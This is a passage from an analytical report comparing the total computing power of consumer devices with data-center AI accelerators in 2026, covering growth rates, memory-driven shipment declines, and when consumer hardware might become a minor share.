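Some reasonable counting choices would also make the two sides about equal at 8 bits in mid-2026, when consumer devices had about 91,000 EOPS and running data-center accelerators had about 51,000. Counting phones by their GPUs' 16-bit rate instead of their NPUs would reduce the consumer total to about 54,000 EOPS. The choice to include phone NPUs therefore affects the comparison more than any plausible error in the number of graphics cards.

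### Growth on each side

Consumer computing power now grows mainly because people replace old devices with faster ones. The number of smartphones in use rises only about 2% a year. If the number of devices stays constant and each lasts equally long, total computing power eventually grows as fast as the rated speed of new devices, so if each year's model is 10% faster than the last, the total grows 10% a year.

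Gaming cards improve only modestly between generations in any one number format. The RTX 5090, for example, is 27% faster in FP8 than the RTX 4090. The total capacity of gaming cards in use has recently grown faster than that because many people are still replacing much older cards, including some without tensor cores.

The same effect is stronger in phones. A new generative-AI phone with a 35-TOPS NPU may replace one with about 4 TOPS, a nearly ninefold increase. This helps explain why the 8-bit total for all consumer devices grew about 20% in the first half of 2026, while the 16-bit total, which leaves out NPUs, grew 12%. Growth in the 8-bit total should slow once most phones in use have a fast NPU, unless new NPUs also improve quickly. The 60% annual growth that Azhar and colleagues found since 1971 came partly from billions of people getting their first computer or phone, which can't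 happen again on that scale.

Data centers grow by adding chips as well as replacing them. Epoch AI found that the largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and that AI chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply 2.2-fold annual growth in the computing power the companies can buy, reasonably close to the measured 2.5-fold growth in sales.

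Epoch AI expected annual capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026 and warned that rapid growth might not continue after that. It noted that this spending already used most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies.

Even if accelerator sales stopped growing, the crossover date would hardly change, because current sales are so large compared with the existing stock. If chipmakers kept selling 9.5 million H100e a quarter, roughly the estimate for the third quarter of 2026, running accelerators would reach about 61 million H100e by mid-2027. Consumer devices would also have about 61 million at 8 bits if they kept adding 3.7 million a quarter. The crossover would come well after 2027 only if accelerator sales fell or the consumer total were much larger than the central estimate.

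### How the AI boom affects consumer devices

Data centers also compete with makers of consumer devices for memory chips. AI accelerators need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make from the same basic type of memory chip that phones and PCs use for working memory. When manufacturers devote more of their production capacity to data centers, they make less memory for other buyers and prices rise. Device makers then have to charge more, include less memory or accept lower profits.

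The effect is clearest in phones. In June 2026, Counterpoint Research forecast that the year's shipments would fall to 1.08 billion, about 175 million fewer than in 2025. IDC expects a larger fall.

The evidence for other devices is weaker:

- **PCs:** Makers bought 2.5% fewer PC processors in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but such a small fall can have many causes.
- **Consoles:** PlayStation 5 shipments fell in 2026, but the console was nearly six years old, so sales might have fallen anyway.
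- **Graphics cards:** Shipments reached a four-year high in the second quarter of 2026 despite soaring memory prices, then fell 9.9% in the third. The total for the first nine months was 35.1 million, still 7% more than a year earlier.

When shipments fall, people keep their old phones and PCs for longer, so the total computing power of the installed base still grows, but more slowly. Giving a device less memory can prevent it from running larger AI models, but it doesn't lower the device's peak arithmetic rate.

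The fall in phone shipments has only a small effect on the comparison. Counterpoint expects 45% of the phones shipped in 2026 to be generative-AI phones. If total shipments had not fallen and that share had stayed the same, buyers would have received about 78 million more generative-AI phones. If each had 35 TOPS and replaced a 4-TOPS phone, they would have added about 2,400 EOPS, or 1.2 million H100e. Accelerator makers sell that much in about 12 days at the estimated rate for the third quarter of 2026.

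The true loss may be even smaller. Memory makes up a larger part of the cost of a cheap phone, so higher prices probably reduce sales of slow phones more than fast ones.

Each graphics card has more computing power. If shipments in 2027 were a fifth (9 million cards) below their 2025 level, gaming PCs would add about 2,200 EOPS, or 1.1 million H100e, less than if shipments had stayed at that level. A 10% fall in shipments of PCs without gaming GPUs would reduce yearly additions by only about 200 EOPS, assuming a fifth of those PCs would have had a 45-TOPS NPU. A million fewer PlayStation 5s would reduce additions by 20 EOPS, or about 10,000 H100e.

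Even if all these declines happened together, they would bring the 8-bit crossover forward by only a few weeks. The data-center boom reduces the consumer share mostly by adding accelerators.

### The case that consumer hardware is now minor

Most new computing power already goes to data centers. In the first half of 2026, chipmakers sold about 13 million H100e of accelerators. Consumer devices gained about 7.5 million H100e at 8 bits and 2.2 million at 16 bits, after allowing for replacements. Data centers received about 63% of the new capacity at 8 bits and 86% at 16 bits. Their share of existing capacity will move toward these percentages unless the split of new capacity changes.

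Some companies now have as much computing power as whole classes of consumer devices. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, the same as the total 8-bit computing power of all game consoles in use. Google owned about 5 million H100e, including chips not yet running, more than all consoles and all PCs without gaming GPUs combined.

Consumer devices' remaining majority at 8 bits also depends on phone NPUs, whose advertised ratings are hard to check. Without phones, consumer devices would have had about 43% of the 8-bit total at the end of September 2026. At 16 bits, where the evidence for consumer chips is better, the central estimate of their share is about 40% and falling.

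Peak ratings probably overstate the practical importance of consumer hardware, since most devices are idle for much of the day. DeLong guesses that clouds, supercomputers and company servers do about 80% of the world's useful computing with a small fraction of its computing power. DeLong's totals are unreliable, but the point about idle devices doesn't depend on them.

### The case that it is not

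Consumer devices still have the larger total at 8 bits, the format that Epoch AI uses for its H100 equivalents. The central estimate of their share in September 2026 is 60%, or 54% if every accelerator sold counts as soon as it is delivered. If accelerators are measured in 8-bit operations, a fair comparison also has to include the NPUs in phones, which do the same kind of arithmetic.

The consumer total also leaves out some hardware, including tablets, many of which use the same chips as phones and laptops. If 100 million tablets in use averaged 10 TOPS, they would add 1,000 EOPS, which would raise the consumer share slightly.

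Consumer hardware isn't negligible even under the least favorable assumptions. If we project the low case to September 2026 and compare it with all accelerators sold, plus 10% for makers missing from the data, the consumer share is about 22% at 16 bits and 41% at 8 bits. The consumer total at 16 bits would be about 13 million H100e, more than twice what Google owned at the end of 2025.

Measured by nominal peak capacity, the case that consumer hardware still has more than a minor share is stronger for now. Consumer devices have lost their majority at 16-bit precision but still hold 40% of the combined total. If "minor" means less than a fifth of that total, consumer hardware would become minor under the central estimates in early 2028 at 16-bit precision and in late 2029 at 8-bit, provided accelerator capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.
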